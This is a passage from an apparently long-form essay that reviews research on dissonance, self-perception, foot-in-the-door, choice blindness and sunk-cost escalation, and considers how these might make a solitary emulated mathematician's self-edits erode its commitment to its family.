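| Wrote about other topics after the same reminder | 6.91 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

Arguing for the policy made students support it more. Compared with the third group, their final attitudes were 0.26 standard deviations more favorable, and their attitude change was 0.31 standard deviations greater. Having a choice about whether to argue for it made no detectable difference. The free-choice group supported the policy 0.03 standard deviations less than the other group that argued for it, whereas the theory predicts more support. The margin of error rules out an advantage for the free-choice group of more than about 0.04. The study was based on Croyle and Cooper's 1983 experiment, which found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations with ten people in each group.

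Support for the policy rose by about one point on a nine-point scale among students who argued for it, and by nearly half a point among those who wrote about something else. Arguing for the policy therefore accounts for only about half a point of the increase, and the students were still firmly against paying more afterwards.

It isn't clear why the essay had any effect. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says the effect "tends to support the core hypothesis" of dissonance theory, and the students who argued against their own view did report more conflict and discomfort. But among those who were free to refuse, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to the policy, which is hard to explain if discomfort drives the change. Perhaps students with the strongest objections felt worst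 and changed their views least, or perhaps those who had changed their minds forgot feeling bad. Vaidis and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to answer this.

The students may also have persuaded themselves with new arguments, since someone who spends five minutes thinking of good uses for higher fees may come up with one he hadn't considered. Or they may have inferred their attitude from what they had written, as self-perception theory proposes. Vaidis and colleagues think the reported discomfort counts against self-perception, but people can feel uncomfortable and change their minds for another reason.

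### Was the low-choice group really unfree?

In a good defense of the theory, Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that the students who were simply told to write still rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9, close to the middle of the scale. These students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too, in which case the study compared two groups that were both justifying themselves.

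*From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (Pauer, Linne and Erb, 2024) reanalysed the data by how free each student said they had felt, rather than by what the experimenter had told them. Students who argued for the policy moved towards it only if they reported a high degree of freedom, as the original theory would predict.

Sleegers and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the large study, were not convinced. Nine earlier experiments had low-choice groups that felt even freer than the one in the large study, and all nine supposedly supported the theory. They also point out that the reanalysis shows only a correlation. A student who strongly opposes higher fees may both resent having to write the essay and keep the same opinion, which would produce the same pattern without any dissonance. Among students who wrote about other topics, those who felt freer moved less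 towards the policy, which the theory cannot explain.

Other objections concerned face masks, the length of the essays and the unrelated task at the start, which might have made the essay seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply to the objection about the task that people are almost always doing something else beforehand, such as washing dishes, so if a short task is enough to remove the effect, the effect would seldom occur in ordinary life. This seems right, and it also applies to the emulation, which would make most of its edits in the middle of a working day.

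They also examined 104 earlier induced-compliance studies. These averaged about 17 people per condition, the largest had 70, and none was preregistered. A study would need about 86 people per condition to reliably detect an effect of typical size for social psychology. Studies with much smaller groups would often miss a real effect, and published results would tend to exaggerate it.

The reply about the low-choice group still has force, because no study on this scale has compared requested or instructed acts with acts that people initiate themselves. One group of students agreed to a polite request and the other followed a polite instruction. Both situations are far from that of the mathematician, who thinks of an edit, decides on it and carries it out without anyone asking. Acting entirely on one's own initiative might produce more dissonance than either, or it might produce less, because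 people rarely set out on their own to do things they disagree with. The study removes most of the reason for believing that self-chosen edits create unusually strong dissonance, though it does not refute the claim.

In any case, the mathematician might not feel that it chose the edit freely. It could say that the proof required the edit, much as a student could say he lied because somebody paid him twenty dollars.

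### Conscripts and fraternity pledges

*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* argues that people who have given up years or suffered real hardship mostly don't come to approve of what they went through. It cites studies of military conscription under both democratic and authoritarian governments. Such cases are a stronger test of whether people generally come to approve of their experiences than laboratory experiments, which last an hour and require very little of participants.

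Draft lotteries are useful here because chance decides who is at risk. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker studied American men subject to the 1969 Vietnam draft lottery. Men whose numbers made them likely to be drafted turned against the war more than those with safe numbers, rather than coming to accept it, and they became more liberal. In Argentina, by contrast, a 2022 study by Ertola Navajas and colleagues found that men drafted by lottery had a more military outlook decades later. A year of military training could have produced that outlook without any self-justification.

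Neither result tests the classic theory well. A conscript can explain being in the army by the fact that he was forced to join, so the theory doesn't predict that he will start to like it. The American result counts against a broader idea, that people come to approve of whatever happens to them.

An older study of the same American draft lottery is a better test. Barry Staw (1974) studied college students training as reserve officers, many of whom had joined to avoid being drafted as ordinary soldiers. The lottery then gave some of them safe numbers, which removed that reason. Among students whose contracts already bound them to stay, those with safe numbers came to like the training more than those who still needed it to avoid the draft. They had chosen to join, couldn't easily leave, and no longer had an outside reason to be there. An emulation would be in a quite similar position if it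 edited itself for the sake of a project and then found that the project didn't need the edit. However, this is only one study, and other people enforced the students' contracts.

Fraternity hazing is a real-life version of Aronson and Mills's embarrassing test. *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* followed six sets of new members through one American fraternity's induction and found little evidence that harsh treatment binds people to a group. The induction lasted ten weeks and the recruits filled in five surveys, according to The Daily Texan's *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022). Their sense of solidarity rose slightly with the harshness they reported, but much more with how much fun they were having.

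The study covered a single fraternity, and the researchers could not assign anyone to harsher or milder treatment. Cimino and Thomas (2026) say in *Are Hazing Rituals Fungible?* that there is still very little rigorous, direct evidence for any of the main theories of hazing. So the finding doesn't rule out effort justification, though it suggests that enjoyment may matter a good deal more than suffering. The mathematician's first edit turned down its boredom, which made the work more pleasant. Its growing attachment to the proof may come more from that pleasure than from any need to justify its years of isolation.

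### A written case for each edit

The large study's most reliable finding concerns people who write one-sided arguments. The mathematician might do this routinely, for example by recording a justification in its log before each edit. Before lowering its guilt, it might write half a page on how many hours it loses to guilt, how little the family would gain from another account, and how much the proof matters. If the emulation responds as the students did, writing this will make it slightly more favourable to the edit. Whether the cause is discomfort or ordinary persuasion matters little here.

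The shift would be small, and the students gave their opinions immediately after writing. Nobody knows whether such shifts fade within a day or whether a hundred of them over ten years would add up. They may be more likely to add up if the emulation rereads its old justifications when considering the next edit.

Dissonance can also pull a person back towards their original values. Buttlar and colleagues consider "induced hypocrisy" one of the more promising alternatives to the essay experiments. In these studies, people argue for something they already believe in, such as using condoms, and then recall occasions when they didn't do it. Many of them change their behaviour and keep the belief. The mathematician could similarly reread its promise next to a list of the years in which it wrote nothing. This would probably work best before the third edit, because afterwards it might read the list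 without guilt and carry on as before.

Dissonance reduction would probably remain in a solitary emulation, because it doesn't seem to need an audience and the emulation would keep the acts and attitudes that trigger it. But the evidence for this is weaker than the theory's fame suggests, because the experiments on privacy, memory and arousal were small and several depended on the doubtful effect of choice. The evidence that dissonance reduction would intensify because the emulation chooses its own edits is weaker still. The process might well weaken over time, since an emulation that can turn off its discomfort has less need to change its mind. The family would go without the accounts either way, whether the emulation had turned off its discomfort about not writing them or talked itself out of the promise.

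## Inferring one's values from one's own past edits

An emulation that had turned down its discomfort might still adjust its attitudes to match its actions through self-perception, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s as an alternative to dissonance reduction. For example, a man asked whether he likes brown bread may say he supposes he does because he is always eating it, which is the same evidence his wife would use to answer for him.

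According to Bem, people rely most on their own behavior as evidence when their inner cues, such as feelings and memories, are weak, ambiguous or impossible to interpret. Psychology Fanatic's *Self-Perception Theory* quotes Bem as saying that someone in that state is "functionally in the same position as an outside observer". An observer allows for circumstances. A man who eats brown bread on his doctor's orders reveals little about his tastes, and in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, a student paid twenty dollars to praise the dull tasks revealed less about his opinion than one paid a dollar. The theory therefore predicts their result without assuming that anyone felt bad.

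In one of Bem's experiments, students crossed out some of the words on a list. He then trained them to answer questions truthfully while one coloured light was on and to lie while another was on. Afterwards they made false statements about which words they had crossed out, and they were more likely to believe those made under the "truth" light. Later work with the same procedure found that the lights affected recall only when the memory was weak. This fits the theory well, although people care much less about which words they crossed out than about their family.

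At the start, the mathematician doesn't need to infer that it loves its family, because it misses them and feels guilty when it neglects them. By its sixth year, it has removed the loneliness and lowered the guilt. If it then wonders how much it cares, it will have few feelings to judge by and may look at its past actions instead. It stopped writing the accounts, and it chose to remove or weaken two of the feelings that tied it to the people they were for. An outside observer would conclude that it doesn't care much, and the mathematician may conclude the same. So lowering guilt may weaken dissonance reduction but should strengthen self-perception, because it removes an inner cue.

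### Small edits and large ones

Psychologists argued for years over whether Bem or Festinger was right. In *Dissonance and self-perception* (1977), Russell Fazio, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper proposed that both were, but about different acts. When people do something close to their existing attitude, they feel no conflict and adjust their idea of what they think. When they do something they object to, they feel dissonance and try to reduce it.

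In one experiment, students marked which political positions they found acceptable and which they objected to. Each then wrote in support of either the most extreme position they accepted or the mildest one they rejected. Some were given a chance to blame any discomfort on their surroundings. Students who had freely written in support of a position they rejected did not change their attitudes if they could blame their surroundings. Those who had freely written in support of a position they accepted changed their attitudes even when they could blame their surroundings, as one would expect if discomfort did not cause the change.

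Ronis and Greenwald questioned this division between the two theories. Fazio and his colleagues replied in *On the relationship of data to theory* (1979) that neither theory alone could explain all the existing results. A more serious problem appeared later. The experiment measured attitude change by comparing students who had a choice with students who had little, but Vaidis and colleagues found no difference when they made the same comparison with thousands of students. Their result is also a problem for Bem's theory, because an observer should infer less from an act done on instruction. But most of their students strongly opposed the policy they argued for, so the result has little bearing on acts that people find acceptable.

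If the division is roughly right, small edits are more worrying than large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman accepts any position within two points of her own, and that each time she acts at the edge of this range, her own position moves half a point in that direction. After four such acts, a position that was four points away, which she would once have rejected, is just within her range, and she has never felt that she was acting against her beliefs. Similarly, an emulation might be alarmed enough to stop if it removed all its guilt at once, but might never be alarmed if it removed a tenth at a time.

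Fazio and his colleagues measured attitudes after a single essay, so this sequence is an extrapolation. Each half-point shift might wear off before the next act. The range of positions the woman finds acceptable might also stay fixed while her favourite position moves within it.

### The foot in the door

The best-known research on how small acts lead to larger ones is on the foot-in-the-door effect, which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser demonstrated in California in 1966. They telephoned housewives and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list their household products. Among women who heard only this request, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier.

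In their second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" in their front gardens. About 17% of people who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign about safe driving. Nearly half of those who had only signed a petition about keeping California beautiful also agreed, although the large sign concerned a different issue, required a different act and came from a different organization. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a request may come to see themselves as the kind of person who does this sort of thing.

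An emulation could generalize in the same way. Removing its loneliness would not directly change its guilt, but if the emulation came to see itself as someone who removes whatever gets in the way, it would have a reason to consider removing its guilt next.

Freedman and Fraser's groups were small, and nobody has found such a large effect since, according to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*. It reports a direct replication in which the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013. But the effect does not require a requester in the room. In *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001), 1,008 people were invited to a charity's website, and asking visitors to sign a petition on one page made them more likely to comply with a request for a donation on the next.

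In a 1999 review that used meta-analysis, Jerry Burger divided the effect into six processes. Some of them counteract each other, which helps explain why the technique often fails.

| Process | Effect on the response to a later request | Does it need other people? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | People who agreed once see themselves as helpful | No |
| Consistency | People want their later acts to match their earlier ones | No |
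| Commitment | People who have begun something carry on with it | No |
| Attribution | People who agreed for money or under pressure learn less about themselves | No, though money and pressure usually come from someone |
| Conformity | People go by how others responded | Yes |
| Reactance | People resent the pressure of another request and refuse | Yes |

Solitude removes conformity, which can raise or lower compliance, and reactance, which protects people from escalating requests. The other four processes remain. Burger also found that the effect is stronger when people actually carry out the first request, when that request takes some involvement, and when the second request continues the first. The mathematician's edits meet all three conditions. Nobody asks the mathematician for further edits, but the mathematician thinks of them anyway.

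Self-perception is hard to separate from the other processes. Snyder and Cunningham tried in *To comply or not comply* (1975) by asking some people to answer 50 questions by telephone, which almost everyone would refuse, and others to answer only eight, which nearly everyone agrees to. A different organization then asked for answers to 30 questions. Those who had agreed earlier were more willing than people who had received no first request, and those who had refused were less willing. This fits self-perception, because people who learn from their own conduct should learn from their refusals too.

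Dolinski reasonably objected in 2009 that people receive several requests on an ordinary day, grant some and reject others, so it is odd that one small favour should change how they see themselves. Gamian-Wilk reviews the controversy in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique* and still thinks that a changed self-image can make people more compliant. Even if Dolinski is right about ordinary life, his objection has less force for the emulation, because it receives no requests and rarely edits itself, so each edit should stand out.

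### Acts that nobody follows up

If past conduct alone were enough to make people continue in the same direction, a good deed should lead to more good deeds even without a series of requests. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) examines this in two meta-analyses. In the experiments it covers, people did, recalled or imagined something good or bad, and then had another opportunity to behave well or badly.

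In foot-in-the-door experiments with requests for help, people who had done a first good deed were 0.44 standard deviations more helpful afterwards. In the other experiments that measured good behaviour, the average effect was almost exactly zero. Ferguson and colleagues also found no reliable tendency for one bad act to lead to another. If anything, people who had done something bad were a little more inclined to do good afterwards.

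This is the best evidence against a strong effect of self-perception on conduct. The theory predicts more consistency when people really act than when they only imagine acting, and more when both acts concern the same issue. Ferguson and colleagues found that neither factor made a reliable difference after they controlled for other differences between experiments. The test is imperfect because foot-in-the-door experiments always involve real acts and a larger second step, while the other experiments vary a great deal. Ferguson and colleagues also say that no current theory readily explains the whole pattern.

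Their review also describes an experiment by Kristofferson and colleagues in which people who gave token support to a cause in private later helped it more, while those who gave it in public did not. A public act may only show that someone wanted to look good, so a private act is better evidence of what they value, and all of the emulation's acts are private. But this is one experiment, and other experiments on the effect of an audience gave conflicting results.

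The tendency to make up for bad behaviour would help the mathematician. After a year of silence, for example, it might write its family a long letter. Some psychologists think that guilt drives this tendency. If so, the third edit weakened the tendency. Ordinary people don't slide from one bad act to the next, but this is only partly reassuring because they still had their guilt.

### Defending a choice one did not make

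People can also infer their attitudes from acts they never performed. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the fifteen trials he secretly handed over the other face instead. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. Many explained their "choice" by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness. In a later experiment, people who had accepted a switched face were more likely to pick it when they saw the same pair again.

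The effect extends from faces to moral opinions. In 2012, the same group gave 160 people a survey on moral questions and secretly reversed two of the statements they had responded to. About 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and just over half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

The most relevant experiments for value drift came in 2018, when Thomas Strandberg and his colleagues altered people's answers about political issues and then followed their attitudes. The participants, 140 in the first experiment and 232 in the second, corrected only about half of the false answers. Their attitudes moved towards the false answers they had accepted and were still different a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also given reasons for the false answer. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the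 alterations, but people more involved in politics did not.

Some people may have accepted an altered answer to avoid an awkward conversation, but politeness would hardly explain why they rated the issue differently a week later. The shift was larger when people gave reasons for the altered answer, so part of it was probably ordinary self-persuasion. It also occurred when they gave none, so merely believing that one holds an opinion seems to have some effect. A week is a long follow-up in this field, but it is very short compared with the emulation's decades alone.

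Nobody would be there to switch the mathematician's answers, but its record of itself could still become inaccurate. Suppose it lowers its guilt to get through a difficult chapter, intending to restore it afterwards. A program that summarizes the log might reduce this to "prefers work to family". If the emulation reads that line five years later, accepts it and thinks of reasons why it was true, it will be acting much like Strandberg's volunteers. The original entry should therefore remain available, in the emulation's own words. The mathematician's analytical skill should help it notice such errors, but caring about the subject doesn't guarantee that it will.

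### What the edit log leaves out

Even an accurate log can mislead if it contains only edits. It would include the evening when the mathematician removed its loneliness but omit the hundreds of evenings when it felt lonely and made no edit. An emulation that reads such a log may easily conclude that it is someone who removes painful feelings.

A 1981 experiment by Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin shows how this could happen. They used questionnaires about environmental habits, worded so that some students would mostly report good habits and others mostly bad ones. Students whose environmental attitudes were poorly defined then described themselves as greener or less green, depending on which habits they had reported. The wording had little effect on students with well-defined attitudes. Everyone had a mixture of habits to draw on, and the questionnaire affected which ones came to mind.

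The obvious remedy is to record the edits that the emulation considered and rejected. If Snyder and Cunningham were right about refusals, this record would give the emulation evidence that it is also someone who keeps inconvenient feelings. Changing how the entries are worded may help less. Effron and Conway have argued that people act more consistently when they think about what kind of person they are than when they think about a particular act, which would favour a log that describes only acts. But Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two.

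The log should also state what the emulation cared about before each edit. In 1970, Bem and Keith McConnell found that students who had written against their own opinion later misremembered it as close to their new one. On Bem's theory, a written statement of the original opinion should reduce both the misremembering and the change in opinion, because it gives people better information than their acts do. But Greenwald (1975) explains that dissonance theory predicts the opposite, because a reminder of the original attitude makes the conflict more noticeable and so produces more change. An emulation with little discomfort left would presumably have less of this conflict to resolve, so the reminder seems worth having in its case.

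### Readings of its own mind

A human who wants to know whether he loves his sister has to rely on his feelings, memories and conduct. An emulation could in principle measure what happens in its mind when it thinks of its sister and compare the result with a measurement from its first year. If this gave it precise evidence of how it felt, it would have little reason to guess from its log of past edits.

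However, a table of neural activity would be very hard to interpret, and Bem's condition covers inner cues that people cannot interpret. Somebody would have to establish which pattern amounts to caring about one's family. If the emulation did this by checking which pattern occurred when it wrote to its family, its measure of caring would depend on the same conduct that the measure was supposed to replace as evidence.

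A faulty reading of an emulation's values could do harm by changing those values. In 1966, Stuart Valins showed men photographs of semi-nude women while playing what he said were their own heartbeats. The sounds were recordings, and Valins changed their rate during half of the photographs. The men found those photographs more attractive, and still tended to prefer them about a month later. Valins thought the men had looked for something in each photograph to explain their apparent reaction. An emulation that saw a falsely low number next to "affection for sister" might similarly start to remember her faults.

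It is also uncertain how much a clearer view of oneself would help. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked students to sign a letter supporting aid for the homeless and a few days later asked them to help with a food drive. The usual foot-in-the-door effect appeared among students who had a clear, stable idea of who they were. Bem's theory might predict it mainly among the others, who had more to learn from their own behaviour. Perhaps people with a clear idea of themselves are also keener to live up to it. Knowing precisely how one feels about one's sister is different from having a clear self-image, but the result is a reason not to assume that self-knowledge always prevents escalation.

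Even a perfect reading would show only the mind's current state. If the mathematician measured its guilt after the third edit, it would correctly find very little. The reading could stop it from inferring that it had never cared, but to decide whether it ought to care now, it would need the earlier measurement and a reason to prefer the earlier value.

### Log or reading

Whether the log or the readings have more influence depends largely on which one the emulation believes when they disagree. Before anyone builds an emulation, experimenters could study this by giving volunteers a selective record of their past choices and a measurement of their present feelings, varying the accuracy of each, and seeing which one predicts their next choice. The experiments would need to test strongly held values and follow the volunteers for months, because existing ones mostly do neither. An emulation could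 test itself by having a program occasionally insert a false log entry about something trivial, such as its favourite simulated garden, and later report whether the emulation had noticed. The entries would have to be trivial because Strandberg's results suggest that accepting a false one can change a person's attitude.

Self-perception should persist in a solitary emulation, because it needs only behaviour, some memory or record of it, and uncertainty about one's own attitudes. There is fairly good evidence that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour when they have no firm view, but much weaker evidence that these inferences change what they do later. Strong values partly protect against it at first. It may grow stronger if the emulation keeps a detailed log of its edits and little else, and turns down the feelings that would have contradicted the log. It should weaken if the emulation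 has accurate readings of its own mind and understands them, and if the log includes rejected edits and a statement of what the emulation cared about at the start.

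## Sunk costs and commitment to a failing course of edits

Self-perception and dissonance reduction can make a doubtful edit seem better than it was, but some edits clearly fail. Suppose the mathematician spends five months on an approach it would once have dropped within weeks, and realizes that lowering its boredom was a mistake. It could undo the edit, but people in similar situations often put more into the failing course, apparently more so if they chose it themselves. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

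Commitment to a failing course of action overlaps with the sunk cost effect, in which unrecoverable money, time or effort still affects what a person does next. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2021) mentions an extreme case. In 1978, a senior leader of the Irish Republican Army was asked whether the years of violence had been worth it. He answered that they had achieved almost nothing, but could not give up and admit that people had "died for nothing".

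### Staw's two investments

The standard experiment is in Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He had 240 business students play the financial officer of a declining company. Some chose which of its two divisions should get an extra $10 million for development. They then saw the results of the next five years, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The other students were told that a different officer had made the first decision, and made only the second.

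Students who had chosen a division that then failed gave it about $13 million of the new money on average. The other three groups gave the previously favoured division about $8 million to $9.5 million. When the first investment had gone well, it made little difference who had made it. Staw concluded that the students who had chosen a failing division were trying to justify their decision by making it pay off.

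Later attempts to replicate this result have been less successful. Singer and Singer (1986) ran only the condition in which participants were responsible for the first choice and got bad news, and saw no escalation. Some participants cut the failing division's funds and others split the money about evenly. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), used Staw's scenario with 365 Polish speakers. Participants gave more to whichever division was doing better, and having made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports "partial support" for Staw.

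Real losses may affect how people respond to a failing investment. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, ran a version of the experiment under the usual rules of experimental economics. Their participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they were responsible for the investment. Eyster and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of company takeovers by Marius Guenzel. When events after a company had committed to a takeover raised its cost, the company became less willing to sell what it had bought, but much less so if the chief executive who had led the deal had since left. This study is better evidence than any role-play because it covers large sums and several years. But a chief executive's departure removes both a private need to have been right and a reputation to protect, so we can't tell from the study which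 of them mattered.

Two other differences between the groups may help explain why the responsible students in Staw's experiment invested more. First, according to Białek and colleagues, these students also had to briefly justify their first choice in writing, a step that the Polish version left out. Writing a one-sided case can by itself slightly shift the writer's opinion, as it did for the students who argued for higher tuition fees. Second, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues argued in 2009 that people who choose a division generally choose the one they like better, while people who inherit a decision would often have made the other one. A responsible student might then invest more simply because he still prefers that division, rather than to justify his first choice.

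Neither doubt is much comfort to the mathematician. It picks edits that it likes, and it may well write down its reasons.

### Causes that need an onlooker

A manager may keep a failing project going to save face, to keep his job, or because he expects to have to justify wasting the first ten million. These reasons require other people, but some reasons would apply even to someone completely alone. He may want to keep believing he is competent, expect the project to recover, or think it is too close to completion to abandon.

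Researchers know less about the social causes. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of some 35 years of research, found that several distinct factors contribute to escalation. It concluded that researchers had concentrated on the project and the decision maker's psychology and neglected social and structural factors.

One large experiment has since tested the effect of being watched. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) gave 1,589 participants a scenario in which a chief executive has completed 90% of a product's development when a competitor launches a better one, and asked them to decide whether to finish it. Some participants knew that their partner in a later game, played for money, would see their choice and could send them more or less money because of it, while others knew that the partner would never see it. Being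 watched made no detectable difference to their decisions, and the margin of error is consistent with only a modest effect in either direction.

Participants had a reason to escalate when watched, because observers in another of the experiments entrusted 29% more money to people who had persisted. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may already have internalized how others would judge them. If so, an emulation would carry that standard into isolation. Sleesman similarly told Delaware Public Media that much of escalation comes from cultural values that favour never giving up. However, the participants were anonymous online workers making one hypothetical decision, and none had a job or reputation at risk.

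Other people can also stop escalation. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, found that in commercial lending, monitoring loan officers more closely or replacing them reduced commitment to bad borrowers. But faced with this intervention, some officers avoided downgrading a borrower's risk rating and escalated their commitment to that borrower. The mathematician has no one to monitor or replace it. If it made a rule to undo every edit it rated a failure, it might similarly become reluctant to give that rating.

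### Causes that work in private

A sunk cost can influence people even when nobody else knows about it. In an experiment that Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported in 1985, some people who had just asked for a season ticket at a theatre's ticket window got an unexpected discount, while others paid full price. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, but the difference disappeared in the second half. Other theatregoers could not see what they had paid, so they had no obvious audience for their extra attendance.

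In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) had people work to earn a lottery ticket and then offered to swap it for one that was better in every respect. Twenty-three percent kept the worse ticket. People's tendency to overvalue what they own explained only about a third of the effect. However, *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes the effect as well documented in surveys but the evidence from actual behaviour as "limited and inconsistent".

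Some apparent sunk cost effects may come from being nearly finished, because a project that has used 90% of its budget is usually about 90% complete. When Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied the two separately in 1993, closeness to completion increased people's willingness to invest, but the amount already spent did not. Finishing a nearly complete project is often sensible because little more has to be spent.

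### A model of justifying the past

Eyster and colleagues offer a formal account of why a person might make a second mistake to avoid admitting the first. Someone makes a choice, learns how things turned out, and then chooses again. At the second choice, he wants a good outcome, but he also wants his whole course of action to look right. He can make it look right by adopting somewhat different preferences, which the model calls a rationale. His second choice maximizes

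(1 − γ) × u + γ × (v − v\*)

Here u is the value of his whole course of action under his real preferences, v is its value under the rationale, and v\* is the value, also under the rationale, of the best course he could have taken from the start. So v − v\* is zero if the rationale makes his actions look ideal, and negative otherwise. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about having been right.

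In their example, a man pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away, and on the day of the game there is a snowstorm. He values the game at $180 and puts the cost of the drive at $200, so he would be down $120 if he went and $100 if he stayed home. But if he persuades himself that the game is worth $300, neither buying the ticket nor driving through the snow looks like a mistake. He goes if γ is above 1/6. If the ticket had been free, he would stay home, because he would have no mistake to justify.

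The mathematician's failed edit has the same structure. Suppose it can either undo the boredom edit or add a compensating edit that makes it more impatient, so that it will again abandon unpromising work. Either would be better than leaving the first edit as it is. To use invented numbers, undoing the edit wastes time and trouble, a loss of 2. Adding impatience keeps the long stretches of undisturbed concentration, which are really worth 6 to the mathematician, but it causes disruption and side effects, a loss of 9.

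| Course of action | Value by its real preferences (concentration worth 6) | Value by the rationale (concentration worth 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Never edit | 0 | 0 |
| Lower boredom, then undo it | −2 | −2 |
| Lower boredom, then add impatience | −3 | 0 |

The mathematician's real preferences favor undoing the edit. But undoing it admits an error under either set of preferences, because never having edited would have been better by 2. If the mathematician adds impatience and persuades itself that concentration is worth 9, its two edits together look as good as never having edited. With γ at 1/2, undoing totals −2. The second edit totals half of −3 plus half of 0, or −1.5, which is higher, so the mathematician adds impatience. The same happens for any γ above 1/3.

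The result depends on how far the mathematician can exaggerate the value of concentration. If it could not believe that concentration was worth more than 8, it would need a γ above 1/2 to choose the second edit, and if the limit were 7, it would never prefer that edit. Eyster and colleagues argue similarly that nobody pays $20 to exercise a worthless financial option just because he paid $100 for it, since no plausible preference makes losing $120 better than losing $100. An edit should therefore be easier to abandon if the mathematician has judged it from the start by something it can't reinterpret. The number of correct lemmas it proves would be a better measure than a feeling of concentration.

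A compensating edit leaves the mathematician less like the person who went into isolation. Undoing the first edit would restore its old boredom, whereas adding impatience leaves it with two altered feelings. The impatience may also spread beyond mathematics, so that the mathematician finds the yearly accounts for its family intolerably slow to write. If it then lowers its guilt about skipping them, it has made a third edit to treat a side effect of the second.

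The model does not include such a chain. It covers two choices, and the person's real preferences stay the same throughout, so drift would also require the rationale to persist after the decision. In people this might happen through habit or self-persuasion. The emulation could do it directly by editing itself so that concentration really was worth 9, and its past would then contain no mistake by its new preferences.

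The emulation could also use its editor to escape the problem. Eyster and colleagues note that someone who could adopt a "stoic" rationale, by which every course of action is equally good, could always excuse his past choices and would have no reason to distort his next one. Editing itself to care less about having been right would lower the emulation's γ and have much the same result: it would readily undo a bad edit. But caring about having been right may also make people careful before they choose, so this edit might have drawbacks that the model leaves out.

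Rationalization can also discourage editing. Eyster and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, someone who did too much or too little the first time will tend to make the same error the second time. If the mathematician came to regret refusing a harmless edit, it might turn down the next one too, to justify the first refusal. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester study similar errors in experiments with innovation managers, and find that having persisted with a doomed project affects later escalation differently from having abandoned a promising one.

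It is less certain how well the theory describes people. Part of its support comes from the older dissonance experiments, which have the weaknesses already described. The same formula also fits an employee who can influence the standards his boss judges him by, so evidence that people choose as the model predicts would not show that they do so in private.

### The only person responsible

Organizations are advised to hand a failing project to somebody new. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon found conditional support for this advice in a working organization, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*. The mathematician has nobody else to take over, so it makes every edit itself and also judges whether the edits worked.

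After enough edits, the emulation might see its earlier self as a different person and feel free to reverse that person's decisions. This would help only partly if people also persist with things because others have invested in them. In a hypothetical case from a 2018 study by Christopher Olivola, people were more inclined to go on eating a bland cake when someone else had put time and money into it. Disowning its earlier self would also make the emulation less likely to keep that self's promises, which would leave the family worse off.

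Past effort may influence an emulation less than it influences a person. Editing a feeling might take it an evening, and sunk time seems to influence people less than sunk money. Dilip Soman reported this difference in a 2001 study, which Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) tried to replicate in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*. If the mathematician removed its loneliness on Monday and disliked the result on Tuesday, it would have little invested in the edit.

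The mathematician has given up more once it has lived with the edit. If it considers restoring its loneliness in the ninth year, admitting that the removal was wrong would mean admitting that it gave up nine years of caring about its family's company for a proof that is still unfinished. Its position is much closer to the IRA leader's than to that of a student dividing imaginary money. Those nine years could also affect its moral judgement. *Wronging past rights* (Meyers, Białek and colleagues, 2019) found that people considered a harmful and futile course of action more acceptable once somebody had already invested in it.

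| Cause of escalation | Needs other people? | Verdict for the solitary emulation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving face | Yes | Vanishes, except for standards it has internalized | Moderate: one large experiment found no effect of being watched |
| Risk to one's job | Yes | Vanishes | Follows from having no employer |
| Accountability to others | Yes | Vanishes, along with the restraint it provides | Moderate for the restraint, from bank lending |
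| Defending one's competence | No | Remains, but weakens if the emulation cares less about having been right | Mixed: replications of Staw disagree |
| Optimism about recovery | No | Remains, and may intensify with nobody to contradict it | Weak |
| Closeness to completion | No | Remains for the proof, but hardly applies to edits, which have no natural end | Moderate |
| Sunk costs | No | Weaken for a recent edit, remain for one it has lived with for years | Mixed, and almost none of it covers years |

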